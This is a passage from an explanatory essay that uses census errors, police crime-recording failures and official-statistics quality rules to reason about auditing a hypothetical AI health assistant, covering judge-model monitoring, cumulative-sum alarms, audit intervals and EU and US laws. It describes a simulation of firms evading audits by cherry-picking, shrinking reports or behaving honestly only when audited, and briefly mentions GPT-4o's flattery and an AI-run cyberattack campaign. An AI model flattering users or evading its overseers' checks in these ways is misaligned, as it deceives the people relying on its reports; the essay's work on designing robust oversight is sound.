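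Many local errors were far larger. The 2011 figures for London come from GLA Intelligence's *2011 Mid-Year Population Estimates* (2012), an analysis for the Greater London Authority, and the 2021 figures from the ONS:

| Area | Year | Estimate carried forward | Census-based figure | Change to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newham | 2011 | 242,387 | 310,460 | +28.1% |
| Brent | 2011 | 260,700 | 312,245 | +19.8% |
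| Westminster | 2011 | 256,136 | 219,582 | −14.3% |
| Camden | 2021 | 280,403 | 210,968 | −24.8% |
| Westminster | 2021 | 270,864 | 205,759 | −24.0% |
| Cambridge | 2021 | 125,119 | 144,714 | +15.7% |

The City of London had even larger errors, 38.5% in 2011 and 24.9% in 2021, but it has so few residents that its percentages are erratic. In 2021 about nine in ten local authorities had errors within 5%.

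Camden's population estimates rose every year and implied growth of 27% over the decade, but the census-based figure implied a fall of 4.4%, according to the ONS. The gap of about 70,000 people averages 7,000 a year. If the yearly errors had been that large but random in direction, they would have partly cancelled out, typically leaving a gap of about 22,000 after ten years. Errors in the same direction add up, so checking twice as often would halve the largest gap. The pandemic may explain part of Camden's gap, because the 2021 census took place while some people were living away from central London.

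A new reference measurement corrects the figure but may not remove the cause of the error. The 2011 census showed that the ONS had overestimated Westminster's population, and ten years later the overestimate was even larger. A better method can reduce such errors. When the ONS tried a new way of assigning international migrants to local areas, the 2011 error for London fell from 264,000 to 108,000 and Newham's fell from 28.1% to 10.2%, although the estimates for Southwark and Kingston got slightly worse.

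A small total error can also hide large errors that offset each other. After the 2021 census, the ONS traced most of the national gap to causes such as migration and late death registrations. It could not explain the remaining 40,400 people, the net result of counting 297,000 too many males and 256,600 too few females.

The census can also be wrong. According to DMAG's *2001 Census* (2004), the 2001 census differed from the carried-forward estimates by 1.1 million people. Statisticians later concluded that the census had probably missed many men aged 25 to 49, and revisions over the following years raised London's 2001 population from 7.19 million to 7.32 million. An operator that finds a large gap between its monitoring and an audit should therefore check both for errors.

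After a census the ONS also revises the figures for earlier years. *Revised annual mid-year population estimates, UK* (2013), for example, raised the figure for mid-2010 by 497,500. But by then governments have already used the old figures to distribute money. Newham's mayor complained that the undercount had cost the borough funding, and a Westminster MP said the lower count there could cost the council £10–15 million a year.

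The ONS now publishes an uncertainty range for each local authority's population estimate. It calculates the range by running its method 1,000 times with different plausible values for migration and the census base. According to ONS's *Local authority quality of population estimates for England and Wales* (2026), the range was narrower than 5% of the population in over 90% of local authorities in 2021, but in only about half by 2025. It widens fastest where many people move in and out. York and Calderdale both have about 210,000 residents, but more people move in and out of York, and its estimate is more uncertain.

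The health service would face the same problem if doctors audited the judge model in January and the service kept applying January's correction. By June, patients might be asking different questions and the judge might be making different mistakes. The service should therefore repeat the audit soonest for the parts of its work that change fastest, even if other parts handle more conversations.

### Measuring a part every year

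A country can also measure part of its population every year instead of everyone at once. The American Community Survey, which replaced the long census questionnaire in the United States, goes to about 3.5 million addresses a year. The Census Bureau publishes one-year estimates for areas with at least 65,000 people. For smaller areas it combines five years of answers, which cuts the margin of error by more than half.

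The five-year figures are slow to show a change. If poverty in a small town has been 10% for four years and jumps to 15% in the fifth, the five-year figure will be about 11%. The survey also doesn't replace the census. The Census Bureau adjusts the survey's results to match population estimates carried forward from the last census, so errors in those estimates can carry over into the survey.

France has used a rolling census since 2004. In towns and villages with fewer than 10,000 people, the statistical office INSEE surveys everyone once every five years, covering a fifth of these places each year. In larger towns, it surveys about 8% of homes each year, or 40% over five years. Every year, INSEE combines five years of results into a new population figure for the middle year. These figures are about three years old when they take effect. The official populations that took effect in January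 2024 described January 2021.

The health service could run a rolling audit in the same way. Instead of reading 24,000 conversations once a year, doctors could read 2,000 a month, and the service could publish both a monthly figure and a 12-month average. If each monthly figure had a standard error of 0.16 percentage points, as in the earlier audit example, the 12-month average would have a standard error of about 0.05 points. But if the rate of unsafe advice rose by one point in the latest month, the monthly figure would show the whole rise, while the average would rise by less than a tenth of a point.

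The 12-month figure would be more useful for small groups because it would use about 240 conversations with recent immigrants instead of 20. A rolling audit would also let the service update the correction for its judge model every month.

### How long a change can go unnoticed

Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the assistant's conversations contains advice that could kill someone, and an update raises this to 2 in 10,000. An audit of 5,000 conversations would find an average of 0.5 cases before the update and 1 after it. The auditors would have a 61% chance of finding no cases before the update and a 37% chance after it, so they could not tell that the rate had doubled. To have a better than 80% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, they would have to read about 100,000 conversations, which would take 5,000 hours at three minutes each.

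The full log of 1,000,000 conversations a month would contain about 100 cases before the update and 200 after it. Chance alone would rarely move the monthly count by more than 20, so anyone who could count the cases correctly would easily see the rise.

A judge model may not count dangerous conversations accurately enough to detect a rise. Suppose it flags all of them but also 0.4% of the safe ones, about the false-alarm rate in the earlier audit example. If dangerous conversations doubled from about 100 to 200 a month, its monthly total would rise from about 4,100 to 4,200, a change small enough to be chance. Doctors would therefore need to check the flags to detect the doubling. This would take them about 205 hours a month, far less time than reading 100,000 random conversations.

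Even a perfect check cannot detect a change before it takes place. If audits are a year apart and a change is equally likely at any time, it will go unexamined for six months on average. In this example, the update adds about 100 dangerous conversations a month:

| Time between checks | Average wait | Extra dangerous conversations before the check |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 6 months | 600 |
| Three months | 6 weeks | 150 |
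| One month | 2 weeks | 50 |
| One day | 12 hours | 2 |

These figures assume that every check detects the change at once, which an audit of 5,000 conversations could not do. They also leave out the time needed to complete the audit and correct the fault.

### Why daily checks cause false alarms

The table seems to favour checking as often as possible, but every check can also give a false alarm. A test at the 5% level will wrongly report a change one time in 20 when nothing has changed. If the operator runs such a test every day on that day's conversations, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is

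$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 0.79$$

or about 79%. If it tests five kinds of harm in each of four age groups, it will get an average of one false alarm a day. Testing the running total each day instead of the latest day's figures reduces the problem, but the chance of a false alarm in 30 days is still more than a quarter.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* warns that people have to sort and confirm alarms, and that this burden may grow as AI systems and their monitors expand. Staff who investigate a false alarm every few weeks may also stop taking alarms seriously.

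The operator could require stronger evidence each day, but it would then be slow to notice a moderate rise that continued for a week. A better method is the cumulative-sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for factory inspections. It keeps a running total of how far each day's count is above a chosen level:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

Here *x* is the number of cases that day, *S* is the running total, and *k* lies between the normal daily average and the average the operator wants to detect. The total never falls below zero, so a long quiet period cannot offset a later rise. The chart raises an alarm when the total reaches a set limit.

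The assistant has about 33,000 conversations a day. The doctors would confirm an average of 3.3 dangerous ones a day before the update and 6.7 after it, so the operator could set *k* at 5 and the limit at 10. The first six days after the update might look like this:

| Day | Confirmed cases | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 |
| 5 | 7 | 8 |
| 6 | 7 | 10 (alarm) |

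No single day here is strong evidence of a problem, since even a count of 8 or more would occur by chance about once in seven weeks. Several fairly high days in a row set off the alarm. The total on the chart was last at zero on day 1, which suggests that the trouble began around then, so engineers can look for anything that changed around that date.

The operator can choose between fewer false alarms and faster detection:

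| Rule for an alarm | False alarms when nothing has changed | Average time to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Seven or more cases in one day | About 19 a year | 2 days |
| Running total reaches 6 | About one a year | 4 days |
| Running total reaches 10 | About one in 22 years | 6 to 7 days |

The first rule is close to a daily test at the 5% level. It detects the doubling fastest, but its alarms are very unreliable. Waiting two more days removes almost all the false alarms. With the limit at 10, about 20 extra dangerous conversations would occur before the alarm, so a service that considers this too many might prefer the lower limit.

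These figures assume that cases occur independently and that the number of conversations stays steady. If one popular health rumour leads many patients to ask the same question, the chart will raise more false alarms. An operator whose service is quieter at weekends should adjust *k* to each day's volume.

Another remedy is a confidence sequence, which gives a range for the true rate that is designed to stay valid however often the operator checks the data and whenever it decides to stop. At any one time, the range is wider than an ordinary confidence interval.

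Neither method can correct a faulty measurement. If the judge model misses a growing share of dangerous advice, the count may stay flat or fall while patients face more danger, much as Camden's estimates kept rising while its population probably fell. The operator can also miss a slow rise in the count if it keeps updating its baseline to the latest few months. The operator therefore still needs regular audits that include unflagged conversations.

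### Different intervals for different risks

Two recent proposals would set the interval for each part of an AI company separately. In their January 2026 proposal for auditing leading AI developers, Brundage and colleagues give these examples:

| What the auditor assesses | When |
|---|---|
| Governance, safety culture, security and plans for responding to incidents | About once or twice a year |
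| Training runs, releases, later changes to a model, and incidents | When they happen |
| The model's behaviour in use, software settings and patterns of use | Continuously, with automated alerts |

They note that auditors should consider the risk and their own uncertainty as well as the speed of change. This answers the objection to the York example that a part of the system that changes slowly may still need frequent checks if a failure there would be disastrous.

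*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, from December 2025, considers audits by a team that works for the company but reports to its board. In most industries, such teams typically review high-risk areas every year, moderate-risk areas every one to two years and low-risk areas every two to three years. The paper recommends yearly audits as a minimum for AI companies but warns that the findings may be out of date months before the next audit. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that people using its model for cyberattacks were still closely directing the attacks. By November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign carried out mostly by AI.

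A full audit can take several weeks and requires interviews, documents and follow-up from the same engineers who are responsible for safety, so the paper suggests half-yearly or quarterly audits mainly after serious incidents or for the highest risks. For a sudden problem, it describes a narrower review that takes six to eight weeks. That is still far too slow for a first response to an alarm about dangerous medical advice, so the operator's own staff would have to act before the auditors finished.

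Continuous auditing, in which software tests the company's controls all the time, would find some problems sooner and spare staff repeated requests for evidence. But the company would have to build the system, pay engineers to maintain it, and protect the large amounts of sensitive data it collects. Audit teams often lack the necessary technical skills. Somebody also has to check the auditing software, which may need automated checks too. The paper calls continuous auditing the least mature of its options and recommends it alongside periodic audits.

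Neither proposal includes a test of whether its suggested intervals would catch more problems. Both proposals draw on experience in other industries, so an operator should treat the intervals as starting points and change them as it learns how quickly its results go out of date. A law may set a minimum frequency, but the operator can check more often where results change faster.

### Events that call for an extra check

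Brundage and colleagues, who want audit findings to lapse when conditions change, acknowledge that nobody has agreed how large a change should require a new assessment. The health service could start with this list:

| Event | Why earlier results may no longer apply | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| An update to the model, its instructions or the servers | The assistant may answer the same questions differently | Put the same questions to both versions, then watch real use closely for several days |
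| A new group of users | They may ask different questions or describe symptoms differently | Have doctors read an extra sample of this group's conversations |
| Access to a new tool, such as one for booking appointments | A mistake may now lead to a harmful action as well as bad advice | Test the tool with difficult cases and make sure the log records every action |
| An incident or near miss | The existing checks may have missed a whole class of failures | Search for similar cases and find out why nobody noticed them |
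| A new judge model or scoring guide | The reported rate may change although the assistant has not | Apply the old and new methods to the same conversations |

The list of triggers for an extra check should include more than new models. In August 2025, for example, a routine server change made Claude's routing error much more common.

A near miss occurs, for example, when a pharmacist stops a patient from following the assistant's advice to take two drugs together. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* notes that established high-risk industries systematically record near misses, but no widely used system does this for AI. Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether to include harm that could have happened but didn't. The health service should include it, because the same advice could reach a patient who never speaks to a pharmacist.

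An operator that changes something every day cannot fully review every change, but it can run a short automated test after each one and save full reviews for large changes. Small declines can still add up, as small yearly errors did in the population estimates. Suppose each of ten updates lowers the assistant's score on a 1,000-question safety test by 0.3 percentage points. A drop that small could easily be due to chance, so every update might pass, even though together they would lower the score by 3 points. The operator should therefore compare each new version with the last fully audited version, as well as with the version it replaces.

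## What if the organisation being checked shapes the numbers?

The ONS gains nothing when its population estimate for Camden is too high. But a police force trying to meet a target can gain from recording too few crimes, and the operator of an AI system can gain from reporting too little harm. Inspectors in England and Wales have measured how much reported crime the police leave out of their records, but found it much harder to establish why the police leave it out.

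### How the police figures lost their quality label

England and Wales measure crime in two ways. Interviewers for a household survey ask people which crimes they have experienced in the past year, and the police count the crimes they record. In the year to March 2026, the police heard about only 36% of the incidents in the survey, excluding fraud and computer misuse, according to ONS's *Crime in England and Wales* (2026). The police count also misses crimes that are reported to officers but that they don't record. An officer under pressure to bring crime down has a reason to leave out a doubtful case.

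The UK Statistics Authority's *Crime Statistics in England and Wales* (January 2012) confirmed the crime figures as National Statistics, an official mark of quality. Two years later the Authority withdrew the label from the police figures. These had by then been diverging from the survey for a decade, and serving and former officers had told MPs that some forces routinely manipulated them, according to Full Fact's *Police crime figures not good enough for National Statistics quality mark* (2014). Andrew Dilnot, the Authority's chair, told Parliament's Public Administration Select Committee that an earlier report had raised concerns about a lack of regular audits since 2007–08. The Authority also found that the ONS, which publishes the figures, knew too little about the quality of the police data to reassure users, according to Police Professional's *UKSA Downgrades Police Crime Statistics*.

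The police inspectorate, HMIC (now HMICFRS), examined every force that year because of concerns about the effect of performance targets. It estimated that the police had failed to record more than 800,000 crimes, nearly a fifth of those they should have recorded. HMIC's *Victims let down by poor crime-recording* reports relatively little firm evidence that anyone had put undue pressure on officers to manipulate figures. But of 8,600 officers and staff who said they made recording decisions, 39% reported that performance and other pressures were distorting those decisions. If enough people settle doubtful cases in the convenient direction, they can distort the figures without anyone giving an improper order.

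Recording has since improved greatly, according to HMICFRS's *How effectively do the police record crime?*:

| | 2014 | 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all crime recorded | 80.5% | 94.8% |
| Share of violent crime recorded | 66.9% | 93.6% |
| Share of sexual offences recorded | 74.2% | 95.9% |
| Crimes left out in a year | Over 800,000 | About 285,000 |

For *The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales*, the Office for Statistics Regulation (2024) interviewed nine police forces, and all nine said that inspections had been instrumental in improving crime recording. Some large gaps remain. Police had recorded only 51.9% of the crimes involved in cases they closed as antisocial behaviour aimed at a particular person.

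Better recording has made the trend harder to interpret. The police recorded 3.6 million crimes in the year to March 2015 and 5.2 million in the year to March 2026, a rise of 44%. The survey's main total, which, unlike the police figure, includes fraud, fell by 14% between 2017 and 2026. The ONS attributes much of the police increase to better recording. A rise in the recording rate from 80.5% to 94.8% would alone add only about 18% to the count, so other changes, such as those in police activity and the counting rules, probably contributed too.

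An AI operator that installs a better judge model will face the same problem, because its count of unsafe conversations will rise even though patients are no less safe. If its managers or customers look only at the count, the operator has a reason to keep the worse judge. Publishing the share of unsafe cases that the judge catches, as HMICFRS does for crime, would weaken that incentive.

Inspection can also distort the figures. Several organisations told the Office for Statistics Regulation that some police forces record doubtful crimes because they fear failing an inspection. HMICFRS estimates that 2.3% of recorded crimes should not be in the figures. Similarly, if an auditor penalises an AI operator only for missing unsafe advice, the operator has an incentive to flag almost everything. The auditor should therefore count false alarms as well.

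The police figures had still not regained their label in the October 2026 edition of ONS's *Crime in England and Wales*, although the survey had it. The UK Government had planned to meet the Authority's requirements by spring 2015 and then apply for reassessment. In February 2015, the National Statistician reported good progress on all 16 requirements (Pullinger, 2015, *Police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales*). Nine years later, the regulator had more confidence in the data but made ten further recommendations to be addressed before it would reassess them. The ONS published an action plan in February 2025.

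The survey also lost the label for a time because of low response rates, and regained it in October 2024. For part of that period, neither measure of crime had the regulator's full endorsement.

### A toolkit that asks about incentives

A year after the police figures lost their label, the UK Statistics Authority published a standard for all official statistics that use administrative data. Its *Administrative Data Quality Assurance Toolkit* (2015), which puts the standard into practice, requires agencies to investigate the people and organisations that produce the records as well as check the data file. The accompanying guidance, *Using the Quality Assurance Matrix*, says agencies should understand how the motivations of those who enter the data can affect it.

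The toolkit covers four areas of practice, which the health service could apply to its assistant:

| Area of practice | What an agency investigates | A question for the health service |
|---|---|---|
| Operational context and data collection | How and why people record the data, and whether targets distort it | Does anyone's bonus or contract depend on the rate of unsafe advice? |
| Communication with suppliers | Agreements about the data and regular contact with those who provide it | Do engineers warn the people who calculate the rate before changing the logs? |
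| Suppliers' own checks | How suppliers check their data, and what audits have found | Who tests whether the logs are complete, and who sees the results? |
| The agency's checks | Its own tests, comparisons with other sources, and what it tells users | Has the service compared its rate with clinicians' labels and published the difference? |

For each area, the agency chooses one of three levels of assurance. At the basic level (A1), it reviews the arrangements and publishes a summary. At the enhanced level (A2), it evaluates them and publishes a fuller description. At the comprehensive level (A3), it investigates them, identifies the results of independent audits and publishes detailed documentation. Doing nothing (A0) breaks the official code of practice.

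The appropriate level depends on the risk of poor data and on the public interest in the statistic:

| Risk of poor data | Lower public interest | Medium public interest | Higher public interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | A1 | A1 or A2 | A1 or A2 |
| Medium | A1 or A2 | A2 | A2 or A3 |
| High | A1, A2 or A3 | A3 | A3 |

According to the UK Statistics Authority, the risk is high when many bodies collect the data through complex processes with little independent verification. Public interest is high when, for example, a statistic concerns an important public health issue. A published rate of unsafe medical advice would therefore be of high public interest. If the logs also came from several partner apps and nobody outside the service checked them, the rate would need comprehensive assurance. A count of server errors for the engineers' own use would need much less.

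The agency makes the first judgement and has to justify it, but the regulator can demand a higher level. This matters because an organisation with something to hide would prefer to rate its own data as low-risk.

The toolkit is used to assess how carefully an agency has checked its data, so complying with it doesn't prove that a figure is accurate. Publishing a standard also doesn't ensure that people use it. In 2024, nine years after the toolkit appeared, the Office for Statistics Regulation found that the Home Office, the ministry that collects the police data, still had a limited understanding of how forces checked their own records. The regulator told the ministry to start using the toolkit.

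### Testing audits against a dishonest reporter

An auditor who knows that a firm has a reason to mislead may still design an audit that the firm can evade. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a firm that tries several ways to evade an audit.

In their July 2026 version, the firm reports a rate in each of 12 rounds, numbered 0 to 11, which represent six years of half-yearly reports. A higher rate makes the firm look better. The true rate starts at 50% or 30% and then moves slightly at random. In every round the firm chooses what rate to report and whether the report covers 1,000 cases or only 100. The auditor commits to a plan first, and the firm then chooses its behaviour. In the rounds it audits, the auditor learns the true rate and flags the report if

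$$|r - m| > 1.96\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}$$

Here *r* is the reported rate, *m* is the true rate and *n* is the number of cases in the report. The right-hand side is the usual margin of error, so a report on fewer cases can be further from the true rate before the auditor flags it.

Burnat and Davidson tested five kinds of misreporting. At the health service, the reported rate might be the share of conversations with safe advice:

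| Behaviour | In the simulation | Possible equivalent at the health service |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The firm reports the true rate from two rounds earlier | The operator presents an old figure as current |
| Constant bias | The firm adds 5 percentage points in every round | The scoring guide ignores missing warnings |
| Cherry-picking | The firm makes five estimates and reports the highest | The operator tries five judge models and publishes the best result |
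| Shrinking the report | When the true rate is below 40%, the firm reports on 100 cases and adds 5 points | After a bad month, the operator leaves most partner apps out of the figure |
| Honesty when audited | The firm adds 5 points only in rounds without an audit | The operator applies the full scoring guide only in months when auditors visit |

They combined these with five audit policies:

- **Single:** one audit, in round 5.
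- **Regular:** an audit every third round, starting in round 2.
- **Random:** four audits in rounds drawn at random, which the firm knows in advance.
- **Minimum size:** regular audits that also flag any report on fewer than 500 cases.
- **Escalating:** audits in rounds 4 and 8, then in every later round once the auditor has seen a gap of more than 4 points.

The table gives the average round, over 30 runs, in which the auditor first flagged the firm. Runs without a flag count as 12, and "never" means that the auditor didn't flag the firm in any run.

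| Behaviour | Single | Regular | Random | Minimum size | Escalating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 10.1 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 8.7 |
| Constant bias | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Cherry-picking | 5.7 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| Shrinking the report | Never | Never | Never | 2.0 | Never |
| Honesty when audited | Never | Never | Never | Never | Never |

The runs for shrinking the report started at 30%, so that the firm used this method in every round. The runs for the other methods started at 50%.

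### Small reports and predictable audits

When the reported rate is 50%, the threshold for a report on 1,000 cases is about 3.1 points, so every audit policy catches a constant bias of 5 points. With 100 cases, the threshold rises to about 9.8 points and the same bias goes undetected. Auditing more often doesn't help. Under the escalating policy, the auditor sees a suspicious gap in round 4 and audits every remaining round, but the gap never exceeds the threshold. If reports must meet a minimum size, the auditor catches the firm at the first audit.

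The same could happen with rarer events. Suppose the true rate of unsafe advice is 1.7% and the health service reports 1.0%. If its report covers 2,000 conversations, the threshold is about 0.4 points, so an auditor would flag the 0.7-point difference. If the report covers 500, the threshold is about 0.9 points and the service passes.

A minimum size also flags an honest firm that has few cases, as Burnat and Davidson note. An alternative is to make the operator prove that its system is safe enough, for example by using a random sample and a 95% confidence interval to show that the rate of unsafe advice is below 2%. If 5 of 500 sampled conversations are unsafe, the upper limit of the interval is about 2.3%, so the operator fails. If 20 of 2,000 are unsafe, the upper limit is about 1.5%, so it passes. A small sample makes it harder to pass under this rule, but failing doesn't imply that the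 operator was dishonest.

No policy in the table catches a firm that is honest only when audited, because the auditor announces even the random audits in advance. Burnat and Davidson therefore also tested random audits whose dates the auditor kept private. The auditor took 1.3 rounds on average to catch a firm that added 5 points in every round, and 2.1 rounds to catch one that guessed the audit dates and was honest on those. It caught both firms in every run.

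An auditor of an AI system can wait until the operator has submitted a year of monthly figures and then choose which months to check, since the conversations are already in the log. It may therefore not need to keep a calendar of checks secret. This works only if the operator keeps the conversations and cannot alter them.

Repeated audits can also wrongly flag honest firms. In Burnat and Davidson's simulations, a single audit flagged an honest firm with ordinary sampling error about 5% of the time, and a series of four did so in 17 to 20% of runs. A stricter threshold cut the rate for the series to 6.5% or less, but under regular audits it delayed the detection of cherry-picking from round 2.7 to round 4.2.

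The simulation shows how particular audit rules can fail, but it contains no data from real firms, so it provides no evidence of how common this conduct is. Burnat and Davidson chose some of the settings so that the tricks would work. Their simulated auditor knows the true rate exactly, whereas a real auditor of medical advice has to rely on clinicians who sometimes disagree. Because the simulation has no rewards or penalties and its firm doesn't learn from being caught, it can't show which behaviour would benefit a firm.

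The European Union requires large online platforms to report their content moderation decisions to a public database. Burnat and Davidson cite a 2025 audit of this database by Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, which found inconsistencies in what the platforms reported. The audit did not establish that any platform meant to mislead. Their reports could also differ because the platforms host different content, interpret the categories differently or use different reporting software. As with the police, an auditor who finds unreliable figures has enough reason to correct them without knowing the motive, but would need more evidence to accuse anyone of fraud.

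### What protects official statistics

Several organisations with different interests handle the police figures. For an AI system, the operator may do nearly all of the same work:

| Task | Police-recorded crime | The health assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the records | Police forces | The operator |
| Set the counting rules | The Home Office | The operator |
| Publish the figure | The ONS | The operator |
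| Check a sample of records | HMICFRS | Clinicians chosen by the operator |
| Decide whether the figure deserves a quality label | The Office for Statistics Regulation | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires it |

Professional independence offers some protection by letting statisticians choose the methods and decide when to publish, without interference from ministers. It could not protect the police figures, because the distortion began with the officers who recorded the crimes. An AI company can give its measurement team some independence by having it report to the board instead of to the managers responsible for the product. The police experience suggests that separation within an organisation can help. The Office for Statistics Regulation found that forces with a dedicated crime-recording unit had more control over the quality of their data than forces that left recording to frontline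 officers.

Statistical agencies also need a right to the data. The United Nations' quality framework calls for adequate access to government and private records, according to *Assuring quality in the new data ecosystem*. But the ONS does not have the individual crime records and can only check whether the totals look consistent. Outsiders who want to check an AI system usually depend on what the company lets them see. Burnat and Davidson cite their own research on a similar problem with social media, where X, Reddit, TikTok and Meta restricted the automated access that independent researchers used.

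Published methods let outsiders look for mistakes. In *Spotlight on Quality*, its framework for economic statistics, the Office for Statistics Regulation also asks producers to tell users before they change their methods. AI companies sometimes publish detailed methods, as OpenAI did for its tests with real conversations, but they can usually decide which results to release and when.

The last protection is an outside regulator. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *OSR publishes report on the quality of police recorded crime statistics* explains that a committee of non-executive directors oversees the regulator's work and proposes its budget, and that no producer of statistics attends the committee. The separation isn't complete, because the regulator and the ONS both belong to the UK Statistics Authority. But the regulator can criticise the ONS publicly without risking the loss of a client,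 whereas an AI auditor hired by the operator may hope to be hired again.

These protections suit some AI data better than others. *Assuring quality in the new data ecosystem* argues that quality frameworks for official statistics can't be applied directly to data in general, because quality depends on what users need and most data have many uses. Engineers may reasonably keep a log that is useful for little besides debugging. But when an operator publishes a rate of unsafe advice to reassure the public, that rate serves much the same purpose as an official statistic.

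### The case for letting developers check themselves

Developers can reply that they know their systems better than any outsider and have good reasons to find faults. In the incidents described earlier, OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering version of GPT-4o within days, and Anthropic's engineers found a harmful instruction by removing lines one at a time. An outside auditor would have struggled to do either as quickly. A developer that ignores such faults may also lose customers or face lawsuits. Public bodies can also check themselves well. The Office for Statistics Regulation found that police forces carried out their internal audits consistently and to a high standard.

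But these incentives are strongest for faults that customers notice. Many users liked GPT-4o's flattery, and patients harmed by bad advice may never complain. The health service most needs to measure this kind of harm, but commercial pressure does the least to expose it.

Developers can still do most of the daily monitoring, because speed and technical knowledge matter most there. The health service could let the developer run the judge model and investigate its alarms, but have a separate auditor choose the audit sample and decide what counts as unsafe. The developer could challenge individual labels, and the auditor would publish the disputed cases separately so that neither side settles them alone.

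## What do current laws and audit proposals require?

Several laws now require AI companies to monitor their systems, pay for outside audits or report serious incidents. None of the laws described here requires an independent auditor to draw a random sample of a system's everyday use and compare it with the operator's own figures. The European Union's rules for social networks and search engines come closest.

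### The EU's duty to monitor high-risk systems

Most duties in the EU's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems, such as tools for recruitment, education and law enforcement, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The providers of these systems are the organisations that develop them or sell them under their own name. Article 72, in the chapter *Post-Market Monitoring, Information Sharing and Market Surveillance*, requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements.

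The article sets no interval. Each provider writes its own monitoring plan and so largely decides what to count and in which cases. The data may come from the organisations that use the system or from other sources, but the duty does not cover sensitive operational data held by law-enforcement authorities.

The European Commission was supposed to impose a common template for these plans, with a list of required elements, by February 2026. An amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The lawmakers wanted to let providers tailor monitoring to their own organisations. But if two providers define a failure differently, their failure rates won't be comparable.

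The monitoring duty's start date is confusing because the omnibus postponed the main requirements but not Article 72. The main requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Article 72 is in a part of the Act that has applied since 2 August 2026, so Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists the monitoring duty as already in force for AI in regulated products.

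The duty probably has little effect yet, because providers would be monitoring compliance with requirements that don't yet apply. The Act also exempts most high-risk systems that are on the market before those requirements begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The health service's assistant could fall under that rule, or under the 2028 date if it counted as a medical device that needed outside certification.

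Because older systems are exempt, a provider that sold one copy of a system before the deadline can keep selling the same model afterwards without new obligations. Some of the systems in longest use may therefore have no legally required monitoring plan.

Another postponed rule, which would help with comparisons over time, will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. If those logs contained the health service's conversations, the service could test a new judge model on the previous six months, but an annual auditor might find that earlier logs had been deleted.

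Article 73 adds a duty to report serious incidents, in most cases within 15 days. The Commission consulted on draft guidance for these reports in September 2025. It had not published a final version when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* described the omnibus.

### Yearly audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit at least once a year, at their own expense.

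ChatGPT became the first generative AI service in this group on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. The first audit period begins four months after OpenAI receives notice, and the auditors must finish their report within a year of the start of that period. The first report on ChatGPT should therefore be ready around the end of 2027.

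The audit may not cover everything people do with ChatGPT. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the DSA's duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users. If somebody asks about a drug and ChatGPT answers without searching the web, the conversation may fall outside the audit.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out how the auditors must work. Some of its rules would be familiar to a statistician:

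- Each audit covers the period that starts where the last one ended, so no months go unexamined.
- Auditors who use a sample must choose it without interference from the platform and justify its size and method. It has to represent the whole period and reflect changes to the service, and where appropriate they must consider groups such as minors.
- Platforms must give the auditors their past and present measurements of compliance.
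- Where the law requires a platform to publish figures, the auditors must check them for serious errors and omissions.

The regulation's preamble suggests that auditors could state a margin of error and explain why it is acceptable. Published figures are worth checking because researchers have found inconsistencies in platforms' content moderation reports.

But the platform strongly influences what counts as passing. Auditors base their criteria on the standards the platform uses to judge its own compliance. If the platform meets a standard that they consider too weak, their conclusion is "positive with comments". Suppose the health service were subject to this rule and its scoring guide counted false statements but ignored missing warnings. The auditors could criticise the guide and still pass the service.

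The auditors must always test the platform's internal controls, its own procedures for staying within the law. They have to test compliance directly only if they have reasonable doubts or think a test is necessary. An audit could therefore follow the rules without including a random sample of what users saw.

Under the omnibus, when an AI system is part of a designated platform or search engine, the DSA's risk assessments and audits are also the first step in assessing it under the AI Act. The Commission's AI Office can also order the company to keep data, and can appoint its own independent experts and auditors. That power could matter more than the yearly audit if a company's figures looked suspicious.

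### State laws on the largest AI developers

In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day and also allows 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to a summary by the software reseller Carahsoft.

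These deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident, so they limit how long it takes to report a problem but not how long it takes to discover one. In Anthropic's routing error, discovery took longer. A developer that monitors its models poorly will have less to report, and one that improves its monitoring may report more incidents even though its models are no more dangerous, just as police-recorded crime rose when recording improved.

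Incident reports can't provide a rate either. According to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, a New York report must give the incident's date, explain why it qualifies, describe it briefly, and state whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. That list doesn't include the number of conversations the developer examined to find the incident.

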